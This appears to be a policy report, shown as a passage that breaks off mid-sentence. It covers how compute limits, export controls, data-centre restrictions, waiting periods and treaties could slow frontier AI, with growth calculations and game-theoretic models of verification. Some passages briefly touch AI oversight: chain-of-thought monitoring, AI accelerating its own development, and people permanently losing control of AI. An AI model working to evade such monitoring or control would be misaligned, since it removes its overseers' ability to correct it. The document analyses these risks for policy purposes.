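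Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while AI chips' performance per dollar has risen about 49 per cent a year since 2023.

Researchers need compute for their own experiments too. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the growth of efficiency, $A$, as

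$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}.$$

Here $K$ is the compute available for research, $L$ is research labour, and $F$ combines them into a single amount of research effort. If improvements get harder to find as methods get better, $\phi$ is below 1. If researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, $\lambda$ is below 1. The constant $\theta$ sets the overall speed.

AI counts as labour in this equation. Once an AI system can do a researcher's job, $L$ is the human staff plus as many copies of the system as the developer can run. Better methods let the same chips run more copies, which then look for further improvements. This labour is already growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. METR thinks help from AI already explains most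 of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

### Estimates of efficiency growth

Nobody can measure efficiency directly, so researchers usually look for newer models that match an older model's test scores after training on less compute. Their estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, the MIT researcher Gundlach estimates about 1.6-fold when the data and model size stay the same. An influential study by Ho and colleagues, covering 2012 to 2023, found a gain of about threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists that estimate with two similar ones, including Amodei's guess of about fourfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold.

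The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025.

MIRI measured the rate at which followers catch up with the leader. A follower can copy published methods or train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. A follower may therefore need far less compute than the company that reached the same level first, so a rate for followers will tend to overstate how fast the frontier could advance with a fixed number of chips.

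The data are also thin, because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model of similar ability, and used about a fifth as much compute. A gain of that size every month would raise efficiency more than 200 million-fold in a year, which is implausible. The Epoch AI essay puts the gain at about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

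### A one-year freeze on training size

Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold in a normal year. If governments forbid training runs larger than today's for one year, efficiency still improves, so effective compute grows threefold. At the end of the year, developers are behind by a factor of five. If they start again from there at the usual 15-fold rate, the lasting delay is

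$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 15} \approx 0.59 \text{ years},$$

or about seven months. With sixfold efficiency growth, it is $\ln 5/\ln 30$, a little under six months.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Basis | Lasting delay from a one-year freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 9.3 months |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 7.1 months |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 5.7 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 4.9 months |
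| 60-fold | MIRI's upper figure | 3.4 months |

The highest estimate of efficiency growth is almost 40 times the lowest, but the delays they imply differ by less than a factor of three. So even though nobody knows the true rate, a one-year freeze would probably delay developers by between three and nine months, provided they restart from the frozen level.

Uncertainty about how fast efficiency grows matters more for a freeze without an end date. If efficiency triples each year, developers would need two and a half years to make one normal year's progress. They would need 1.7 years if it grows tenfold each year, and more than four if it grows 1.6-fold.

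A fixed limit also weakens over time, because developers can do more each year with the same number of operations. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a government would have to keep lowering its threshold, and that developers might eventually train dangerous models on computers too small for anyone to monitor. If a model needs 100,000 chips today and efficiency grows threefold a year at every scale, a single chip will be enough in ten and a half years. With tenfold annual growth it would take five years, and with 60-fold growth less than three.

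### Overhang

A limit on training runs doesn't stop anyone from buying chips. Developers could spend the year of the freeze installing the hardware they would have bought anyway and using it to serve customers. On the first day after the freeze, they could start the same training run they would have started that day without it, five times larger than the old limit, so there would be no lasting delay.

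Critics think a pause followed by a sudden jump in AI capabilities could be worse than no pause. Without a pause, researchers can study each of a series of gradually stronger models before the next arrives, whereas after a freeze they might face the whole increase at once. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls the unused computing power "dry tinder" and says it could lead to very fast progress if an international agreement collapsed.

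A full jump is the extreme case. If developers could immediately train a model only 2.5 times larger, for example, they would be behind by a factor of two, and the lasting delay would be about three months. Many new methods also look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI. Developers coming out of a freeze would have a year's worth of methods that nobody had tried above the old limit.

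A government could also limit chip production, so that less hardware would be available for a jump. But holding sales at their present level would not be enough, because one more year of them would almost double the total computing power sold so far. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so all the chips sold to date add up to only about 1.1 years of sales at the current pace. To stop the stock from growing, a government would have to cut sales to the number needed to replace worn-out chips. That would make a jump much harder, but it would also deprive everyone who wants chips for other purposes.

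Overhang can cause trouble before a pause ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause together while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work. After two years it would need less than six months, even though neither country's AI had improved. Gan chose these numbers as an illustration, but the catch-up time would shrink with other numbers too, because the stock of chips keeps growing.

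### Whether new methods need large computers

So far, efficiency has grown independently of compute. If researchers need large training runs to find better methods or benefit from them, a limit on compute would slow efficiency gains too.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) studied 36 methods behind two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the inventors of each method had used in their published experiments. About half of the methods would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter required almost no calculation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though their inventors often needed many chips at once to test them.

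Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His totals for the compute used to develop each method leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale, so the inventors needed more than he counts, but researchers with less compute would use it more carefully. Among methods that took substantial compute to develop, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If hardware needs also keep growing, the median new method in 2028 will require about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow research, but it would be only a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

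Barnett gives every method the same weight, whether it saved 5 per cent of the compute or 95 per cent. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the savings. They trained small models using the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, the design it replaced from 2017. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

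Gundlach and his co-authors then extrapolated to the training runs of 2023. The move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data accounted for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct. Both changes save more compute in larger runs. In small runs, all the methods they considered cut the compute needed by a combined factor of less than 100 between 2012 and 2023, compared with the factor of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had estimated. Gundlach's team infers that limits on compute "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

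The Transformer is consistent with both studies, even though they seem to contradict each other. Its inventors trained their models on a single machine with eight chips, so they could have invented it even under a severe limit on computing power, but that limit would have prevented most of its benefits. A cap on compute may therefore considerably reduce the value of researchers' ideas without doing much to stop them from having those ideas.

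If a one-year freeze cuts efficiency growth from threefold to about 1.7-fold, the lasting delay rises from seven months to nine and a half when developers restart from the frozen level. If they instead use the overhang to jump straight to larger runs, the delay depends on why efficiency grew more slowly. If it slowed only because existing methods save less at the frozen size, the missing savings return with the larger runs, and the delay is again zero. If researchers couldn't run the experiments that lead to new methods, they still have to make those discoveries, and a delay of more than two months remains.

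The evidence that some methods work better at scale is uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most $10^{18}$ operations, and fewer for the LSTMs, but the results were extrapolated to $10^{23}$. Models have also improved recently without much growth in training compute, which better data could explain more easily than larger scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that efficiency grows equally fast at every scale, but only because there were too few data to test this. A University of Chicago group, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reviewed past advances and found that the largest did need a lot of compute to develop and validate.

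Whitfill and Wu used the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to study whether extra researchers, human or artificial, could make up for missing compute. They measured this with the elasticity of substitution. Labour can largely replace compute if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is near 0, adding researchers achieves almost nothing without more compute.

They got 2.58 from one model and −0.10 from another. The theory rules out a negative value, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first model counts all research compute equally, and the price of that compute fell sharply compared with wages. The second counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and those experiments became more expensive as the models grew. The researchers had only 27 observations, and had to assume that every company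 always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They don't claim to know which model is right. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent model of AI doing AI research, omits this possible bottleneck.

If the second model is closer to the truth, a cap on the largest training runs might speed up the search for better methods. The cap would hold the size of a frontier experiment steady while companies kept adding chips, so they could run more of these experiments each year and more AI systems as researchers. A limit on a company's total compute, or on the share it may use for research, wouldn't have this side effect.

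A limit on research compute would require someone to check how companies use their chips, which outsiders know little about. According to Globaia, METR's visit to Anthropic was supposed to include a check of how the company divides its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached any conclusions.

### Chip export controls

American policy towards China is the nearest thing to a real test of a compute limit. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, and a year later the government restricted those as well. It has since both tightened and loosened the rules. Officials wanted to hold back China, mainly for military reasons, not to slow AI in general.

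China has much less computing power than the United States. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Two data centres give only a rough comparison of the countries, and the controls are not the only possible reason for the difference, since American companies have also spent far more. But a Chinese developer that could buy any chip would have little reason to use less powerful ones.

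The gap between American and Chinese AI models is smaller. The AI Futures Project judges that the United States is about four to eight months ahead, and Amodei says the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. In the growth model, a developer with one-fourteenth of the training compute should be about 12 months behind if efficiency grows threefold a year, or eight months behind if it grows tenfold. Chinese developers seem to be doing as well as would be expected from their chips, or somewhat better.

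Chinese developers can make up for the shortage in several ways. Some rent chips in other countries, and US prosecutors have brought several cases over smuggled ones. They can also learn from American work through published research and distillation, most of which chip controls don't prevent. The AI Futures Project thinks that if American developers stopped, China would need about a year to catch up, longer than its present lag, because there would be nothing new to copy. In Gan's scenario, which uses the same assumptions, 81 per cent of the weaker country's initial progress comes from the leader.

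They are also unlikely to stop Chinese researchers from developing their own methods. Barnett thinks China already has enough hardware for that. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 methods he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, one of the two models in his study.

It is hard to say how many months the export controls have delayed China, because Chinese models might have trailed American ones in 2026 anyway, and there is no similar country without controls to compare it with. A steady lag would not prove that the controls had failed either. Chinese developers would have had to speed up just to keep pace with American rivals whose training compute was growing fivefold a year, and without the controls they might have caught up.

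The export controls probably haven't delayed the most advanced AI at all. American companies develop it, and they want more chips than manufacturers can supply, so Nvidia can sell elsewhere the chips it can't sell in China. The policy also gives China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Unlike the American implant makers, Chinese developers have another supplier, Huawei, and a later agreement to limit chips would have to include Huawei's factories too.

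### Limits on data centres

Chips need buildings and electricity, and local governments often decide who gets both. They usually restrict data centres because of noise, water use or the price of power. In August 2025 St Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents objected to one. Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026, which matters more because developers have planned so many large sites there.

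The pause in Texas is very unlikely to have affected any model that exists today. Developers need about two years to build a one-gigawatt data centre, so the sites now training frontier models got their approvals long ago. Limits on new data centres can take years to reduce electricity use, as in Ireland. The Irish grid operator largely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin in 2022, yet data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 18 per cent in 2022 to 22 per cent in 2024, as companies made fuller use of the connections they already had.

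Developers can also build elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began again in 2022. By then companies had started to build in Johor, just across the Malaysian border. Other developers generate their own electricity, as Elon Musk's AI company did with gas turbines in Memphis.

A rough calculation shows how little one state can do alone. If a state that would have hosted a fifth of all new computing capacity blocks all of it for a year, and developers build two-thirds of the blocked capacity elsewhere, new capacity falls by about 7 per cent. If training compute falls by the same share, the growth model with threefold efficiency growth gives a delay of nine days.

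Even that may be too high for the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that most of the world's AI computing power belongs to other users, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the total supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. In a shortage, they could outbid smaller customers, who would go without first.

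The top AI developers can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips for ever. Epoch AI expects that within a few years they may use so much of the supply that their growth will depend on how many chips the industry makes. If growth in training compute then fell from fivefold a year to 2.5-fold, the current rate for chip sales, effective compute would grow about a quarter more slowly on a logarithmic scale, even without any new policy. Limits on chips or electricity would also begin to affect the leading developers directly, because they would have few other users left to outbid.

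## Rules that bind every developer, and rivals who stay outside

A limit on chips, like any other slowdown, applies only to the developers that a government or an agreement covers. A rival that isn't covered can keep working and take the lead. The risk of stopping alone depends on how far ahead a company or country is and how much the rival has been learning from it.

### What a lone pause gives away

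Suppose a leading developer is six months ahead of a follower and both improve at the same steady pace. If the leader stops for six months, they end up level, and if it stops for a year, it ends up six months behind. In both cases the most advanced AI is delayed by six months, because the follower takes that long to reach the point where the leader stopped and then continues past it. On these assumptions, a pause by the leader alone delays the frontier by at most the length of its lead, and a longer pause puts the follower in front without adding any delay.

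This is too simple if the follower has been copying the leader, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. Gan models this by splitting the follower's progress into its own research, at speed $a$, and copying, which closes a share $\delta$ of the gap each month. If the gap is $G$ when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

$$\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months. To see what this means, measure progress in months of the leader's normal work. The follower starts 6 units behind and gains 1 unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from copying, so $\delta$ is about 13 per cent.

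| Months after the leader stops | Gap left | Follower's monthly progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 12 | about 0 | 0.2 |

The follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. It then has nobody to copy and advances the frontier at a fifth of the old pace.

The 12 months is an assumption, though. Gan took a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's guesses about China, then calculated how much copying would make both figures true. His conclusion that a lone leader can pause for about 12 months is therefore one of his inputs. If the follower gains nothing from the leader, the limit is six months again.

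A leader that slows down can keep its lead longer than one that stops. At half speed in the example above, the leader would always stay ahead, but the gap would shrink towards 2.25 units, and if the leader later stopped, the follower would catch up in about seven months. In Gan's fuller model, where AI speeds up its own development, the leader can stay ahead while using only 0.85 per cent of its compute to make AI more capable, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. That result depends on the follower's own research moving at only about 13 per cent of the leader's pace.

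The AI Futures Project points out that American developers could speed up again if China came close to taking the lead. The commentator Zvi doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up.

American companies have less room to slow down when competing with each other than with foreign developers, because their leads over each other are shorter and they sell to the same customers. A law that binds all of them would solve the problem at home but not abroad, which is why the most ambitious proposals are for treaties.

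### What Amodei wants Congress to require

In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to require safety tests, outside evaluators and regular disclosure from the developers of the most capable models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company also wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. None of these proposals limited how fast a developer could improve its models.

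By November Amodei wanted a limit on speed as well. He proposes five principles for a federal law:

1. Developers assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days keeps a much more capable model from helping to build its successors straight away.
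5. The government can block the training or use of a model that passes certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety and security.

States could pass stricter laws, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

Lifland supports the first three principles and thinks a waiting period is promising. He objects to the fifth and would rather cap the compute that companies spend on AI research, because an inspector can measure compute but must judge whether safety has kept up with capability. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland answers that regulators can't avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, though he would still rather a government made them than a company.

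Zvi expects companies to satisfy the letter of such rules. He doubts anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. His example is Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and keeps its own policy alongside it.

### Limits that the companies would set themselves

OpenAI's leaders want developers to agree on limits among themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes that developers stop at a shared capability threshold until they reach a stated safety milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

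Pachocki would set the threshold mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Companies usually report its logarithm,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th piece of text before seeing it. A lower score is better. OpenAI's scores on its own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced new mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next piece rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further surprising abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50 per cent.

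This measure doesn't go out of date as quickly as a benchmark, but it covers only pretraining. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because the company improved its models in later stages of training. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and would use other measurements too.

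Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company tests its models on different text. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised this objection, and that Pachocki did not give a first limit or a date for one.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the idea further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human intelligence) may exceed people's abilities. They want such limits even for a perfectly aligned system, since people might not be able to control something they can't understand. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls this "a high-level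 idea" and says the details will matter a lot.

Most of those details are missing. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay gives governments no specific role and doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. The leader and follower calculation applies here even if no foreign country is involved. A company that kept to the limit could lose its lead to one that didn't, and might not find out until the rival released its model.

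Rival companies may also need government help to make such a deal. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back a product. He still wants companies to set standards together while Congress works on a law, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

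### A domestic plan and two treaties

The AI Futures Project published a plan for American regulation in the summer of 2026. It would begin strict limits at the latest when companies would rather dismiss all their software engineers than give up AI, which members of its team expect, on their median estimates, between 2027 and 2030. The plan offers four kinds of rule:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies use all their computing power to serve customers, so they have none left for training.
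- **Fixed shares.** Companies use at least 70 per cent of their compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable.
- **Older models for research.** Companies may use an AI model in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A risk ceiling.** Independent assessors estimate the danger from each company, and the government sets a maximum, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month.

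A company could get around the fixed shares by calling any research "safety". The plan therefore requires companies to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that used this share for ordinary research would fund the work alone and give its competitors the results. A company could also pay a customer to generate training data on its chips and send the data back, so the plan bans buying such data and training on customers' use of the models.

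The group wants to turn these rules into an international agreement as soon as possible. In its scenario "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and researchers make their work public.

Lifland uses the name "Plan S" for *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty that cites Asilomar as a precedent. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. The treaty has no fixed end date, and development could resume only when it no longer posed catastrophic risks.

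| Proposal | What triggers it | How long it lasts | Who enforces it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | A much more capable frontier model | 60 to 90 days at first | US government | Time runs out, unless an agency extends it |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Capability rises without matching safety | Not fixed | US government | Safety and security catch up |
| Pachocki's shared limits | Perplexity and other measurements | Not fixed | Nobody named | Developers reach a safety milestone |
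| Altman and Brockman's moving limits | AI gets too far ahead of people | Not fixed | Nobody named | Safety methods or people's abilities improve |
| AI Futures domestic plan | AI can replace software engineers, or earlier | About a year without foreign cooperation | US government and outside auditors | A treaty replaces it, or China threatens to take the lead |
| Plan A | AI reaches the level of top human experts | Five years | US and Chinese governments | Scheduled restart |
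| Plan S | The treaty takes effect | Open-ended | Coalition led by the US and China | Development no longer poses catastrophic risks |

The proposals based on companies' own agreements are the vaguest about enforcement. The two proposed treaties are much clearer, but both depend on two governments that have not agreed to either.

### How a waiting period works

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March. Under Anthropic's trial rule, its researchers can't use that model to make future models more capable until 15 March, though they can use it for safety work immediately. Under a 90-day law, they would have to wait until 30 May. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the delay to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it slows a process that could otherwise speed itself up and gives people time to study each model.

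If each generation helps to build the next, the wait limits how many can follow one another in a year. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26, even if training took no time, and far fewer with realistic development times.

| Waiting period | Most generations a year with instant training | With 60 days of development for each |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 6.1 |
| 14 days | 26 | 4.9 |
| 60 days | 6 | 3.0 |
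| 90 days | 4 | 2.4 |

A 14-day rule therefore matters little as a ceiling while models take months to develop, but it would matter far more if AI systems could build their successors in days.

But researchers don't stop work during the wait, because they can keep using the previous model. The time lost depends on how much the new one would speed up their research. If it would make research 20 per cent faster, they do in 90 days with the old model what they could have done in 75 with the new one, so the company loses 15 days. With a 14-day wait it loses a little over two. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company loses 45 days from a 90-day wait and seven from a 14-day wait. The rule delays companies little when AI progress is steady and a lot when it is accelerating, so people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development have less reason to object to it.

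Longer waits for successive models also overlap. Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At that rate, a company with a 90-day wait would often finish two newer models before its researchers could use the first.

Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from a model with very wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Even so, he thinks Anthropic's 14-day rule would slow AI more than the company's pretraining delay, which delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the same model.

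The assumption about small improvements matters because Amodei's legal version covers models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid the wait by releasing ten small updates to its researchers, none significant on its own, that add up to a significant improvement. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that had completed its waiting period, rather than with the previous update. They would also have to decide whether to compare a follower's model with the best model in the world, which would make only the leader wait, or with the follower's own last model, which would make every company wait.

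The exemption for safety work is harder to police. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability. In Anthropic's trial, the company itself decides what counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches complains about this. A law could rely on evaluators inside the company, but they would need to see the requests researchers make to the model, perhaps thousands a day.

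Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, The Straits Times). A longer wait is safer for Anthropic if its rivals have to wait too.

A waiting period that binds only one country may even raise the risk of catastrophe. Gan models a similar rule, which makes the leading country's researchers use older models while a rival doesn't slow down. The rule lowers the risk from the leader's own AI, but the total risk of catastrophe in the model rises from 80 to 87 per cent. It slows the leader most when its AI is already very capable, which gives the rival time to catch up with equally dangerous systems and weaker safety. The AI Futures Project sees slowing down at that stage as an advantage. Both can be right, because a slowdown then does the most good if everybody joins and the most harm if a rival doesn't. Gan's percentages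 depend on risk levels he assumed, so they only illustrate how this could happen.

### Why an agreement may get harder to verify

Gan mainly asks whether two countries that have both paused development would keep to their agreement. Each would gain from the other's restraint but might gain more by secretly continuing. In his example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race 1.0. A country gets 3.2 if it secretly advances and succeeds, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while its rival advances.

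If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both are back in a race worth 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance $q$ of timely discovery satisfies

$$3.2(1-q)+1.0q \leq 2.5,$$

which means that $q$ must be at least 32 per cent. That is a surprisingly low requirement, and a cheat would still succeed about two times in three. Governments that feared a single success would want much better inspections.

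Inspectors have to find a hidden programme before the cheating country catches up, and the time they have shrinks as both countries add chips during the pause. For the weaker country in Gan's example, it falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a hidden programme would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

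To keep the same chance of timely discovery, inspectors have to work harder, and at some point the inspections cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. In Gan's main example this happens after 18.9 months. The date moves a great deal when he changes the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
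| Inspections cost twice as much | Never begins |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Inspectors also verify equal safety research by both sides | 25.5 |
| The weaker country has as much compute as the leader | Never begins |

These dates are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he also chose the cost of inspections. He assumes that falling behind for a while is a serious loss, though in his own simulation a leader that is overtaken during a three-year pause still reaches the most advanced stage first after it restarts. When he replaces the example's risks with the much higher ones from his wider scenario, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a new race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather fall behind than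 restart, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone.

The dates depend on these choices, but catch-up time shrinks regardless. In the model, an agreement that also stopped computing power from growing would prevent this. Cheaper inspections would also help, most of all between evenly matched rivals, who have the least time to react.

The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside American companies, backed by government enforcement, could check compliance with domestic rules. Governments could hide far more from each other than companies can from a regulator, so a treaty would need physical checks, such as devices that monitor the traffic between chips. Engineers would also have to convert data centres so that they can run models for customers but not train them. If countries reached an agreement before this equipment was ready, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a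 while. Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared chips.

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, much longer than the one in Gan's main example. But Plan A also proposes a stronger threat than restarting development, which is that each side could destroy the other's computing power if the agreement breaks down. It is unclear whether either government would accept this.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

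President Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Trump cites the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules, and has warned that strict rules could slow American progress.

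The US government has supported some voluntary measures, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages companies to let in outside evaluators. Amodei welcomed the accord but argues that voluntary measures aren't enough, because a single company breaking its promises could endanger the public. He also wants tighter export controls on China to preserve the American lead and give developers more time to be careful.

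That part of his plan makes it harder to persuade China's government to accept a treaty. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his September proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". That article is not an official negotiating position, but the complaint has some basis. Amodei asks China to cooperate on safety while asking Congress to deny it chips, so Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the United States wants a slowdown that keeps it ahead.

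According to Amodei, the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help the two governments deal with an accident, but it doesn't commit either of them to slow down or admit inspectors.

Lifland thinks an early American pause would show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations still failed, he would want American developers to resume work as slowly as they could without losing the lead. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei also says that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, so his answer would show whether China is his main objection.

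Congress may change course before the president does. Lotz reported on 30 November that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. Any bill will have to settle whether states can keep their own AI laws. In 2025, supporters of a single national rule tried to block state laws without replacing them with a federal one.

### Whether the rules would protect the leading companies

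In comments quoted by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that Amodei's plan would let companies with large legal teams write the rules and then shut out new competitors. He also complains that Amodei says much about controlling AI but doesn't address how to control the officials who could switch it off.

Anthropic's June framework would exempt most start-ups. The Decoder reports that the rules would cover only developers that train a model with more than $10^{25}$ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A small company could use an existing model without doing the paperwork.

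That answers the complaint as it applies to small companies, but not as it applies to a company growing fast enough to challenge the leaders. Such a company would reach the threshold, and start paying for audits and risk reports, just as it was becoming a serious competitor. Anthropic proposes to review the thresholds every year, and the leading companies would have good reason to take part in each review.

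A speed limit differs from an audit in this respect. If it applies only to models that advance the world frontier, the leader has to wait and its challengers don't, which narrows the lead. A company that wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to ask for such a rule. The effect of a common ceiling on capability is harder to judge, because challengers could catch up to the leaders' level, but the leaders would still have more customers and data centres when that happened.

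Le Pogam's point about officials is stronger against some rules than others. The AI Futures Project concedes that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. Caps on research compute would apply equally to every frontier developer, and an official who made an exception would be easier to catch. Amodei's fifth principle would give officials much more discretion than his waiting period, so a legislator who shared Le Pogam's worry could support the waiting period and vote against the principle.

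## Whether the time gained lowers the risk

Even if every developer obeyed a one-year pause, the next model could be as dangerous as it would have been without one. A pause lowers the risk only if researchers keep working on safety during it, if they can learn something useful from existing models, and if what they learn still applies to stronger ones.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts all three conditions into one model, a companion to his work on international agreements. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Catastrophe in the model means that people permanently lose control of AI.

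### How delay can make things worse

The danger in any month, which Gan calls the hazard, is

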